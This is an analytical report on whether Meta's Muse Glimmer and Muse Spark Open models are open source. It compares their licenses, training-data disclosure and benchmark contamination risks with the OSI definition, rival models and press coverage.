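Muse Glimmer's license has not made Meta more open about data than companies that don't release their weights. The AI Accountability Lab gave Muse Glimmer a C and a D+, the same grades it gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a closed model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is also closed, received a slightly better C+ and D+. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, received an A and an A+.

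## The case that it is open-weight only, and the quotation marks in the press

People who call Muse Glimmer open-weight but not open source usually object to what Meta didn't release, rather than to the license. They rely mainly on the Open Source AI Definition, the OSI's 2024 standard, which covers a model's code and training data as well as its weights.

### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

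The Open Source Initiative begins the definition with four freedoms from the free-software movement: anyone may use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To exercise them, people need the "preferred form to make modifications", which for ordinary software means the source code. For a machine-learning system, that form has three parts:

- Parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, under terms that the OSI approves.
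- The complete code for training and running the system, under licenses that the OSI approves. This includes the code that processed and filtered the data, and the settings used in training.
- Data information, meaning enough detail about the training data for "a skilled person" to build "a substantially equivalent system".

Data information is the most demanding part. Developers have to describe all the data they used, including data they can't share, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labeled and filtered it. They also have to list every source that is public or available from a third party, even for a fee, and say where to get each one.

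Developers do not have to release the data itself, as BigDATAwire (2024) noted when the definition came out. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is slightly stricter on this point and says developers should share any data they legally can. They should describe private data in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

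The older Open Source Definition does not require programmers to publish their compilers, so the OSI had to explain why training code is different. It says compilers are standardized, and a programmer can easily get an equivalent one. Each AI laboratory writes its own training code, and outsiders can't repeat or adapt the training without it.

In its announcement, Meta said it was "open sourcing the model weights", a narrower claim than calling the whole model open source. The definition rules out this claim too, because "Open Source weights" must come with the code and data information used to produce them. But many people would take the phrase to mean weights under an open-source license, and in that sense Meta's claim is true.

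### Muse Glimmer against each requirement

| Requirement | What Meta published | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights under approved terms | Full-precision and compressed weights under Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Code for running the model | Nothing further needed, since llama.cpp and transformers support it | Yes |
| Code for training the model | A description in the technical report | No |
| Code for processing and filtering data | A brief outline of the methods | No |
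| Full description of the training data | One sentence in the model card and short passages in the report | No |
| List of public sources | None | No |
| List of sources available from third parties | None | No |

The weights easily meet the definition's requirement for parameters. Under the definition, parameters "might include" copies from earlier stages of training, but these are only an example. Meta's team released none of the 84 such copies it saved during the last 5% of the initial training run.

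Instead of the training code, Meta offers a technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, dated 26 October 2026. The report is informative, but anyone trying to repeat the work would have to guess at details that code would supply. It says that the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, was lower in the two later phases of training than at its peak in the first, but gives no number. Its account of how the team averaged saved copies of the model is confusing. The team found that copies 200 steps apart worked better than copies further apart, but the report describes the final recipe as using copies "spaced 600 steps apart". Perhaps this means that the four copies covered 600 steps in total.

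The report's description of the architecture contains a similar slip. Some of the model's layers are local and use only nearby text, while others are global and use the whole text. A table in the report gives a repeating pattern of two local layers and one global layer, but the main text and Meta's model card give three local layers and one global. Readers can find the correct pattern in the downloaded files, which have to specify it for the model to run, but they can't use those files to settle a mistake about the data.

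The model card's single sentence on training data only names the kinds of sources Meta used, which correspond roughly to the OSI's categories. The OSI's definition would require a list of the public data, a list of the third-party data, and a detailed description of the data Meta took from its own products.

The technical report adds little about this material. Its section on pre-training data says that Meta filtered each kind of data with fixed rules and quality-scoring programs and removed duplicates, but it doesn't give the rules, the criteria for quality or the amount of data. The section gives the mix of text used to build the Llama 4 tokenizer (35% code, 35% multilingual text, 15% mathematics and 15% English), but no such breakdown for Muse Glimmer itself.

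According to another part of the report, the team assumed 550 training tokens per parameter for designs like Muse Glimmer's when it compared possible architectures. If the final run used the same ratio, the model trained on about 16 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, well under the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Meta is much more open about the data it generated. To make examples of agents at work, the team invented users, giving each one an age, a region and scores on five personality traits. A model then gave each user a job, hobbies, 10 to 14 contacts, and weeks of emails and calendar entries. The model then wrote tasks for an agent to do in that setting, along with criteria for judging the results. The team threw out attempts that failed or contained made-up information. A skilled person could build something similar from Meta's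 description, although it leaves out details such as how many users came from each region.

The definition does not mention distillation, but it seems natural to count Muse Spark's recorded scores as training data too. Since October, outside laboratories have been able to download Muse Spark Open, subject to its license, and could record scores from it. But Meta recorded its scores while Muse Spark was still in training, and a finished model would give different ones.

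Muse Glimmer therefore falls far short of the definition. Meta's public summary of the training content, which received a D+ for usefulness, is not enough to meet it.

### No verdict from the Open Source Initiative

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not appear to have made any statement about Muse Glimmer, and its policy makes one unlikely. It reviews legal documents and does not review individual AI systems, just as it has never reviewed individual software projects. It could criticize Llama because Meta had written new licenses for it, but Muse Glimmer uses the existing Apache 2.0 license, so the OSI has no new license to review.

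However, there is a close precedent from when the OSI was drafting the definition and had volunteers test it on existing models. Five passed, including OLMo and Google's T5. Three others, including BLOOM, would probably have passed with different licenses. Llama 2 failed, as did Microsoft's Phi-2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral.

Mistral released Mixtral's weights under Apache 2.0 and kept its training data secret, which is essentially what Meta did with Muse Glimmer. Since the license was acceptable, Mixtral must have failed the OSI's test because of the missing parts. The OSI warns that these results "are not certifications of any kind", but Muse Glimmer seems unlikely to do better than Mixtral on the same test.

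The closest any open-source organization has come to a verdict on Muse Glimmer is a comment by OpenUK's Amanda Brock, which Saini reported. Brock distinguishes the license from the model, as the definition does.

### What the missing data prevents

OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is the best-known example of the alternative. The institute publishes the weights along with the training data, the training code and copies of the model from many points in its training. Meta itself benefited from this openness. *Muse Glimmer 30B* cites the OLMo team's work as one reason for averaging copies of the weights.

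Researchers can use OLMo's materials for experiments that they can't do with Muse Glimmer, such as training a small version of OLMo without one source of data to see what changes. Meta's team reports that training Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's feedback before the final stage of reinforcement learning consistently improved the results. To test whether that holds with a different mix of data, an outsider would first need the original mix.

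This doesn't mean that people could make an exact copy of OLMo, or that many would try. The OSI acknowledges that even a model's creators find it hard to repeat their own training, which is why the definition asks only for a "substantially equivalent" system. Training at this scale is also beyond most budgets. The commentator Cobus Greyling argues in *Meta Muse Glimmer* that the weights, the license and ready-made software are enough for most teams building agents, and that academics who want to audit where the data came from should expect less. That seems right about who loses out, but people who never audit a model themselves also rely on academic audits.

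#### Bias

Anyone can test Muse Glimmer for biased answers, because testing requires only the weights. Finding the cause of a bias is much harder. Meta's team drew the ages of its invented users from a distribution that favors people between 25 and 35 and excludes anyone under 18. An agent trained mostly on the calendars and emails of young adults might be worse at helping a retired person. Outsiders could check this by giving it tasks from older users. If it did worse, they couldn't tell whether the cause was the invented users, the web documents or something it learned from Muse Spark, so they wouldn't know what to correct.

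With OLMo, researchers can also search the training data. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool checks trillions of tokens for passages that match the model's answer word for word. A match does not prove that a passage caused the answer, but it gives researchers somewhere to start.

The lack of data also affects people who have never used the model, such as authors and Facebook users who can't find out whether their books or posts were in the training material.

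#### Leaked test questions

If a model's training data contains the questions from a benchmark, its score partly reflects memory. Meta's team says it removed benchmark material from the training data and screened every benchmark for contamination. The report does not explain how the team did the screening or how much contamination it found. Screening methods vary widely, and a search for exact copies, for example, would miss translated or reworded questions.

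How much this matters depends on the benchmark. AIME 2026 is an American mathematics competition held in February 2026, a month after the cut-off date for Muse Glimmer's training data. Leaked questions in the web text are therefore unlikely to explain the model's score of 94.7%, although Meta collected the examples for later stages of training separately and gives no dates for them. Muse Glimmer's score of 76.0 on SWE-Bench Verified gives less assurance because that benchmark consists of real problems from public software projects, and the solutions had been online for years.

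Independent testing doesn't solve this problem. Several scores in Meta's report come from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models. Training on the test questions would inflate a model's score no matter who ran the test.

Training on material that closely resembles a test is harder to judge. Gaia2 measures how well agents handle email, calendars and messages in simulated "universes". Its five categories are execution, search, ambiguity, adaptability and time. Meta built Muse Glimmer's practice universes on the design principles of an earlier Meta project, and many of the people behind that project also made Gaia2. The practice tasks covered execution, search, adaptability and time management. Muse Glimmer then scored 43.3 on Gaia2, ahead of Qwen3.6-27B at 40.0 and Gemma 4 31B at 36.4.

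Training a model for the kind of work it will do is legitimate, and the report describes the method openly. But the lead over Qwen is small, and some of it may come from familiarity with the format. A researcher who had the practice tasks could measure how similar they are to the test.

### Critics who want a stricter definition

Some free-software advocates think the OSI asks for too little. When the definition was nearly finished in October 2024, the Free Software Foundation said it could not call a machine-learning application free unless the training data and the scripts for processing it also gave users the four freedoms. It accepted that a developer might have good moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records. The foundation would still call such a system nonfree, though using it might be excusable.

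Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that the public could not reproduce the scientific work behind a system that met the new standard. This is a fair complaint about the standard's wording as well as its aims. The OSI does not check whether a description is good enough for a skilled person to build an equivalent system, and nobody can be sure that it is until someone pays to build one.

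The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies that requiring developers to publish all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, since they often can't legally republish it. Even public domain material is a problem, because a work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. The OSI also points out that its older definition required programmers to provide the materials needed to reproduce their compiled programs exactly, but not to prove that others could do so. Other organizations were free to set stricter standards.

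An article from All Things Open adds that requiring publication would leave open-source systems with smaller datasets than their closed rivals. Some people who release their data also support the definition. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, calling it "a necessary step". EleutherAI's Pythia was one of the five models that passed the trial.

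OLMo weakens the claim about a tiny niche, because its developers trained a capable model on trillions of tokens and published that data. But much of the text comes from web pages whose authors never gave permission for copying, so OLMo might fail a standard that accepted only freely licensed data. The OSI's worry is therefore justified for the strictest version of the critics' demand. It is a less convincing reason to accept mere descriptions of training data from a company that could lawfully publish more.

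For Muse Glimmer, the choice between these standards makes no difference, since Meta has published neither the data nor an adequate description of it.

### Open-washing

Open-washing means presenting a product as more open than it is. In its 2025 statement on the Llama 3 licenses, the Open Source Initiative asked the open-source community to "call out Meta's open washing".

In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University rated more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, license, documentation and means of access. They found that companies widely used "open source" for models that were "open weight" at best. In their view, many companies withheld information about training data to avoid scientific and legal scrutiny.

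Liesenfeld and Dingemanse treat openness as a matter of degree and warn against judging a model by a single feature, such as its license. Their approach helps someone choosing a model more than a pass or fail does, because Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer both fail the Open Source AI Definition, but a German start-up can build only on Muse Glimmer. A rating with a separate entry for each feature would show that Muse Glimmer has an open license, open weights and a fairly detailed technical report, but that there is almost no information about its data.

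Another criticism applies even to models whose developers release everything. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024) that openness does little by itself to spread power, because a few companies control the computing resources and data needed to build large models. Those companies also gain when outside developers improve their systems for free. Muse Glimmer fits this description in one respect, since anyone can adapt it but only Meta had the recorded scores needed to make it.

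The charge of open-washing is weaker for Muse Glimmer than for Llama. The license now gives people what they would expect from "open source", and the technical report lists exactly which files Meta released. But the same report calls the model "open-source" in its first sentence, without qualification, and researchers who know the term from OLMo could reasonably expect the training data to be included.

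### An unexplained pair of quotation marks

Engadget's article of 10 August, the day of the release, puts "open source" in quotation marks in the headline and the first sentence without explaining why. It says that the download is free, that the weights are on Hugging Face and that the model runs on a single graphics card, but it does not mention Apache 2.0, the OSI or the undisclosed training data.

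Its only remark about licensing is that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, "offers more open licensing". It does not specify more open than what, but the obvious reading in context is that DeepSeek's licensing is more open than Muse Glimmer's, which is wrong or at best misleading.

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, and used the same license for its main releases later that year. MIT, like Apache 2.0, is a permissive license that the OSI has approved. It is shorter than Apache 2.0 and doesn't require people who pass on a modified model to state that they changed it, but it lacks Apache's explicit patent license. Some of DeepSeek's earlier terms were stricter than either. The original DeepSeek-V3 weights, from December 2024, came with a custom license that forbade certain uses, including military ones.

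The article describes DeepSeek's models as ones that "can run on local machines", and the remark is even less accurate for those. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and is far too large for an ordinary computer. DeepSeek made smaller versions by training existing models on R1's outputs. Some were Alibaba's Qwen models, under Apache 2.0, and the others were Llama models, under Meta's community licenses. Like Meta, DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

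### How others described the same model

Other publications used the disputed words without quotation marks, and most of them used both terms.

SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) calls Muse Glimmer "an open-source language model" and adds that Meta released its last open-source model more than a year earlier. That model was Llama 4, so the article applies the same label to a model whose license has a user threshold and to one with no restrictions.

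Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* almost reverses the terms "open-weight" and "open source". It describes Muse Glimmer as "open-weight" and names the Apache license, but calls Meta a former "open source champion" because of Llama. It also says that Muse Spark 1.2 will have an open-weight version and will "go open source", so it seems to treat the terms as synonyms.

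InfoQ's *Meta Open-Sources Muse Glimmer* (2026) uses "open-source" as a verb in its headline but calls the model "open-weight" in its first sentence. Grammar may explain some of this, since headlines need a short verb and there is no equivalent one for releasing weights. NVIDIA uses both terms in a single sentence, saying that Meta "returns to the open source ecosystem" with an "open-weight" model. That wording is defensible, since most of the software that people use to run and adapt the model is open source.

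Meta is no more consistent, using one term on its developer site and the other in its technical report. Zuckerberg uses "open source" throughout the passages of his essay that Constellation Research quotes. He also applies the term to the leading Chinese models, whose developers mostly don't publish their training data. In this usage, an open-source model is any model that people can download.

None of these publications says that anyone disputes the term. Engadget at least signals that something is unusual about it, but doesn't explain what.

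### Possible reasons for the quotation marks

Engadget has not explained the quotation marks, so any motive has to be inferred from the text. The simplest explanation is that the writer was quoting Meta. News organizations often put a company's description of its own product in quotation marks to avoid endorsing it, and Meta had used the words that day. The article also puts "weights" in quotation marks, though nobody disputes that Meta is releasing weights. Toward the end, the writer describes Meta as moving in "a more open-source direction", with no quotation marks around "open-source". A writer who seriously doubted the label would probably have kept them.

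The marks could also express doubt about whether Muse Glimmer meets the definition. Critics of the term do use them this way. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta debuts its first ‘mixture of experts’ models* (2025) page lists a *Nature* article by Stefano Maffulli, the OSI's director at the time, with the headline "'Open source' AI isn't truly open". But Maffulli's article is about the dispute, while Engadget's doesn't mention it. A writer with the OSI's objections in mind would have needed only one sentence to say that Meta did not release the training data. The comparison with DeepSeek also makes this explanation less likely, because it implies a problem with the license, the one part of the release that the critics accept.

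Habit explains that comparison better. For two years, careful reporters had good reason to put quotation marks around "open source" when they wrote about Llama, and DeepSeek's MIT license was then more open than Meta's. A writer who assumed that Muse Glimmer had similar terms could have repeated both points. At least one other publication, AInauten, seems to have made that assumption. Its news digest item *Meta Unveils ‘Open Source’ Version of Its Most Powerful A.I. Model* uses the same quotation marks and warns that open source at Meta usually means "open weights plus license clauses". Muse Glimmer's training data is indeed not open, but its Apache 2.0 license doesn't have the clauses that Meta added to the Llama licenses. The evidence for habit is still weak, because Engadget's article never mentions Llama.

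The writer most likely used the quotation marks because the word was Meta's, and most likely made the remark about DeepSeek because of an outdated idea of Meta's licenses. The article also seems to have been written in haste, since it calls the company "Facebook" in one place, so the writer may not have thought much about the punctuation. Still, the marks and the remark together could easily lead a reader to think that Muse Glimmer has a restrictive license and that DeepSeek is the safer choice for a business.

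## Why Meta used Apache 2.0 here and a custom license for Muse Spark Open

Meta does not appear to have said publicly why it chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer. Its announcement and model card name the license without explaining the choice, and Zuckerberg's essay of the same day does not discuss licenses. PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, counted 16 uses of "open source" in the essay and none of "Llama". The closest Zuckerberg came to a commitment was "we will resume releasing some open source models soon", which, as PPC Land points out, gives no model, license, size or date. Meta's motives therefore have to be inferred from what its rivals offered, what it was selling, and what it did two months later with a much larger model.

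### The arguments in Zuckerberg's essay

Zuckerberg considers concentration of power the biggest risk from AI, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He argues that nobody can build a single superintelligence that serves everyone, because people's values conflict, and that spreading the technology widely is safer. If only one person had a superhuman hacking system, that person could break into anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to make their own systems harder to attack.

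He also argues that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure because more people can find and fix their flaws. He opposes restricting access to other countries' open models and wants American ones to be the best.

Like those in Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, these are arguments for releasing weights, and a custom license would have served them almost as well.

Zuckerberg's defense of distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", has more to do with the license. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken the opposite side and lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Repeating the Llama naming rule for models trained on outputs would have looked inconsistent with his essay. But Meta could have dropped that rule and kept the rest of the Llama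 license, so this explains at most one of the changes.

### Rivals of similar size

Meta compared Muse Glimmer mainly with Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Both also use Apache 2.0, as do the two open-weight models OpenAI released a year earlier.

| Model | Developer | Release | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
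| Qwen3.6-27B | Alibaba | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 |

Google's change is the most telling. It had released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which listed forbidden uses and let Google restrict any use it believed broke them. It switched to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, four months before Meta did the same. OpenAI added a short usage policy to gpt-oss that requires little more than obeying the law.

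When Meta wrote the first Llama license in 2023, businesses had few other downloadable models of similar quality and were willing to accept its conditions. By August 2026, a Llama-style license would have made Muse Glimmer the only model in this group with a user threshold or an exclusion of Europeans. Muse Glimmer beat Qwen's model on some tasks and lost on others, so its test results would not have made up for those restrictions. A company choosing between three similar models would have had an easy reason to reject the one that needed a legal review.

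In *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026), Nick Patience of the research firm Futurum similarly concludes that Meta was aiming at computer makers, software vendors and the firms that assemble systems for other businesses, who "will not build a shipping product on a license with conditions attached". This claim is a little too strong, because companies did ship products with Llama in them. It is more plausible for a PC maker that wants to install a model on millions of machines and would have to pass Meta's terms on with every one.

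### Winning back developers

Meta also had a reputation to repair. Patience dates Meta's loss of its lead in open weights to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025, after which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu took a large share of the downloads on Hugging Face. Meta then released Muse Spark as a closed model. The software engineer Addy Osmani, who follows developers' reactions to new models, wrote that for many people the closed release "landed as a loss", because Meta had made open weights mainstream. Osmani understood the decision but hoped Meta would revisit it.

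Constellation Research thinks Meta had "read the room" on business demand for downloadable models, since the cost of running AI had surged and companies wanted more control over the models they used.

If Meta wanted goodwill, the license helped. Willison singled it out for praise on the day of the release. Hugging Face was even more enthusiastic, but it had prepared software support with Meta and so wasn't neutral. Developers would probably have welcomed the weights under a Llama license too, though with more complaints.

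Meta changed its position on openness twice within six months, and a business planning several years ahead needs a more predictable supplier. Apache 2.0 partly addresses this problem, because a company can keep using Muse Glimmer whatever Meta does next, but it does not guarantee that Muse Glimmer's successor will have the same license.

### The revenue at stake

Giving Muse Glimmer away cost Meta very little. Meta had already paid for the training, and Patience argues that it was never going to win much business selling access to a model of this size against Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. People who run the model at home don't pay anyone for access, but they may save Meta money because it doesn't have to pay for their computation.

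Patience identifies two drawbacks for Meta. Meta gets no data from copies run on private computers, whereas customers of its online service can get a large discount by letting it train on their prompts and the model's answers. Competitors can also use Muse Glimmer to train or grade their own models, benefiting indirectly from the money Meta spent on Muse Spark. A Llama-style license would not have given Meta the missing data, and it would have done little to keep competitors from benefiting, because Meta had allowed training on Llama's outputs since 2024.

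Muse Spark differs because Meta sells access to it. In 2024 Zuckerberg could argue that releasing Llama did not hurt Meta, because the company made its money elsewhere. That became less true when Meta opened its Model API, a paid service that lets developers send requests to its models. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 was the first model on the service, and that its output cost a fraction of the $25 to $50 per million tokens that close rivals charged. Meta can afford low prices because advertising pays for much of its AI work.

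Meta still has reasons to want the income. PPC Land reports that Meta had $31.08 billion in capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 and $784 million in free cash flow, the money left after such spending. According to Patience, free cash flow fell 91% from a year earlier.

The difference in revenue explains why Meta used a permissive license only for Muse Glimmer, which earned it next to nothing. Competition doesn't explain this, because Muse Spark Open also faced large Chinese rivals with permissive licenses, such as DeepSeek's R1 under the MIT license. However, American customers who avoid Chinese models had fewer alternatives to a model as large as Muse Spark, which may have made Meta more confident that people would accept its conditions.

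The best explanations for Apache 2.0 are therefore that rival models have permissive licenses and that little revenue was at stake. Meta probably also wanted to please developers, but that reason would have applied equally to the larger model.

### From refusal to release

For a year, Meta had been signaling that it would be more selective about open-sourcing its models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence and said that the company needed to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. In May Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that safety checks had made it unsuitable for open-sourcing.

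Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, again without releasing the weights. Five days later it promised to open them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) said this would happen "in coming weeks", while Patience noted that Wang had promised "an open weight version of Muse Spark 1.2", which could mean a reduced model. Patience thought the quick reversal looked more like a response to events than a planned strategy. That may be right, but a company cannot prepare and test a 30-billion-parameter model in five days, so Meta must have planned at least the Muse Glimmer release well before then.

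Meta released the weights of the larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October, 66 days after promising them. The model uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters for any one token, which makes it much faster to run than its size suggests. It does not seem to be a cut-down model, since *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch programming framework, states that it shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3, a later version than the one Meta had promised.

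#### What happened to the safety objection

The PyTorch team says Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta says it evaluated the model under its framework for the most severe risks and found that it met the thresholds for release, and that a full report will follow.

Users can undo this training, as they can with Muse Glimmer. Meta's TorchTitan software supported fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Muse Spark Open on the day of the release.

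It is also unclear how serious the original objection was. Meta had given Muse Spark 1.0 its lowest risk rating for cyberattacks and loss of control, so those risks were probably not the obstacle. Wang may have meant chemical and biological weapons, or more ordinary misuse, which the framework doesn't cover. Or the commercial reasons for keeping the model closed may have mattered more in the spring than Meta said.

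Along with the August promise, Meta gave the independent members of its board the power to approve the safety criteria for model releases and to review whether each release meets them. This could make later decisions easier to predict, but it covers only safety and does not limit what Meta can put in a license.

### The commercial terms of the Muse Model License

Meta devotes one sentence of its announcement to the Muse Model License and does not say which developers the commercial terms affect. According to press reports, the license's main condition is that a company with more than $20 million in gross revenue in any 12 months needs a separate agreement with Meta to offer the model as a hosted service. In a hosted service, customers send requests to the company's servers and pay for the answers.

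Meta's interest in this business predates Muse Spark. In July 2023, soon after Llama 2's release, Zuckerberg told investors that cloud companies reselling the model should give Meta a share of the revenue. A court filing made public in 2025 showed that Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with some of Llama's hosts. But the Llama license was poorly suited to collecting this money, because its user threshold applied only to the very largest companies. A specialist host with a few hundred business customers could sell access to Llama without paying Meta anything.

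Software companies have used similar terms for years. In 2021, Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, stopped releasing new versions under Apache 2.0 and adopted licenses that restrict selling the program as a hosted service, largely because Amazon was selling it that way. Amazon then took the last Apache version and kept developing it under another name. Meta's competitors cannot do that with Muse Spark, because no version of it has been under a permissive license.

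Moonshot took a milder approach with Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, released in July 2025 under the MIT license with one added condition. If a commercial product or service has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, it must display the name "Kimi K2" prominently in its interface. The company offering the product or service does not need Moonshot's permission or have to pay it.

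| | Muse Spark Open | Llama 4 | Kimi K2 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $20 million in revenue in any 12 months | 700 million monthly users | 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue a month | None |
| What has to exceed it | The company | The company and its affiliates | The product or service | Not applicable |
| Uses affected | Offering the model as a hosted service | All uses | Commercial products and services | None |
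| Duty above the threshold | Separate agreement with Meta | Separate license from Meta | Display the model's name | None |
| Can a company cross it later? | Yes | No, Meta counts users once for each version | Yes | Not applicable |

Moonshot's $20 million threshold is monthly, so a product with steady sales reaches it at $240 million a year, twelve times Meta's annual threshold of $20 million. Reaching Moonshot's threshold also triggers a much lighter obligation.

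Other developers charge a wider range of customers. Under the license for the main models of Stability AI, a maker of image generators, a business with more than $1 million in annual revenue may need a paid license even if it only uses the model itself. ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Model License* notes that revenue from any source counts. Meta's reported term has a higher limit and doesn't affect most users.

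Muse Spark Open still does not meet the Open Source Definition. Its license treats companies differently according to their revenue, and hosting differently from other businesses, so it has the same two faults that the Open Source Initiative found in the Llama licenses. The PyTorch team nevertheless calls the model "a top open source choice for safety".

### A hosting company under four licenses

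Suppose a company rents out access to open-weight models. In its first year it has revenue of $12 million, and it can host Muse Spark Open for free. It charges $1.25 per million tokens that customers send and $4.25 per million tokens that the model writes. In its second year, customers send 2 trillion tokens to Muse Spark Open and get half a trillion back:

- Input: 2,000,000 million tokens × $1.25 = $2.5 million
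- Output: 500,000 million tokens × $4.25 = about $2.1 million

The company earns about $4.6 million from Meta's model and another $19 million from other models, for a total of about $23.6 million. If gross revenue means all of the company's revenue, as it appears to, the company now needs an agreement with Meta, even though less than a fifth of its revenue comes from Meta's model. It would have to negotiate while its customers already relied on the service, which would give Meta the stronger position.

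If the model were Llama 4, the company could grow to any size without asking Meta for permission, but it would have to display "Built with Llama". With Kimi K2, it would have no obligations, because its service earns far less than $20 million a month. It would also have no obligations if it hosted Muse Glimmer.

By contrast, a bank with $50 billion in revenue can run Muse Spark Open on its own servers for its employees without reaching the hosting condition, because it isn't selling access to the model. The size of a business therefore matters less under this license than what it sells.

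The difficult cases fall between the two. A software company with $25 million in revenue might sell an online legal assistant built on Muse Spark Open. Its customers pay for the assistant and never deal with the model directly, so the company is arguably not offering the model as a hosted service. But the model runs on the company's servers and answers customers' questions. Such a company should check how the license defines a hosted service before building the product, since a broad definition would cover much of the software industry.

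#### What the hosts charged

Meta's announcement names seven platforms that offered the model from launch, including Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI. Several are established businesses that probably exceed the revenue limit, so they presumably have agreements with Meta.

*Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison by the website ModelIndex.ai, found that five hosts all charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens on the day after the release. Enterprise DNA's *Muse Spark 1.2* lists the same two prices for the closed model that Meta sells. Companies usually undercut one another when anyone may host a model freely, so the matching prices may mean that hosts of Muse Spark Open face restrictions.

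Meta's agreements might set a minimum price or require a payment for each token, which would leave the hosts little room for discounts. Or the hosts may have copied Meta's price for the launch. One day's prices aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but if the prices stay identical for months, an agreement becomes the more likely one.

Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open can run at home, but its own demonstration used two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. Most of the individuals whom Zuckerberg wants to empower will therefore have to use a host, and they will pay more if the license limits competition between hosts. PPC Land had criticized the essay for considering only a world where one person has superintelligence and a world where everyone does. Muse Spark Open is an example of the case between them, where access is broad but unequal.

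### No exemption under the EU's AI Act

Unlike Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open almost certainly does not qualify for the AI Act's exemption for open-source models, because the European Commission's guidelines rule out conditions like the one its license places on hosting. Kitson (2026) suggests that it does in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

The model may also exceed the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which would rule out the exemption too. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute counts only the active ones. With 42 billion active parameters, Muse Spark Open would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens of training text, a plausible amount for a model of this class. Meta would then have further duties under any license, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks.

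Legal advantage in Europe therefore doesn't explain the custom license well. If Meta had mainly wanted the exemption, it would have used Apache 2.0 again and hoped to stay under the limit.

### Two readings of Meta's strategy

Some observers see a return to Meta's old policy. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) described the August announcements as "a return to the open-weight strategy" that had once set Meta apart. The October release supports this view. Meta kept its promise after a delay that was modest for the industry, and the model is the most capable American one available for download. Other developers can adapt and redistribute it. For example, Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a converted copy for home computers that carries the Muse Model License. Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants its center to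 remain in the United States.

The other reading is that Meta gives away small models and keeps commercial control of large ones. Shortly before it released Muse Spark Open, it launched Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it is keeping closed. Kitson, citing Bloomberg, reports that Wang said Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. By October, Meta had released its small model under a permissive license and its large one under a custom license, and had not made its best model available for download.

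That arrangement is hard to reconcile with parts of the August essay. Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them "for themselves". Meta can reply that selling access to a closed model is different from hiding it, but its competitors also sell access, and Zuckerberg presented Meta as an alternative to them.

TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* argues that custom licenses that keep large technology companies from using a model without permission go against the spirit of open source. It doubts that Meta's models will make AI open to everyone unless the terms change. Meta did change the terms for Muse Glimmer, which uses Apache 2.0. The criticism applies better to Muse Spark Open, although the reported condition in that model's license restricts a line of business and leaves large companies free to use the model internally.

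The evidence favors the second reading, though a model's size matters mainly because it determines whether Meta can sell access to it. The reported condition covers the one activity in which other companies would compete directly with Meta's own service, and leaves nearly everything else free. Hosts now face stricter terms than they did with Llama 4, which counts against the view that Meta has returned to its old policy. Safety does not explain the stricter terms, since a host with $21 million in revenue is no more dangerous than one with $19 million.

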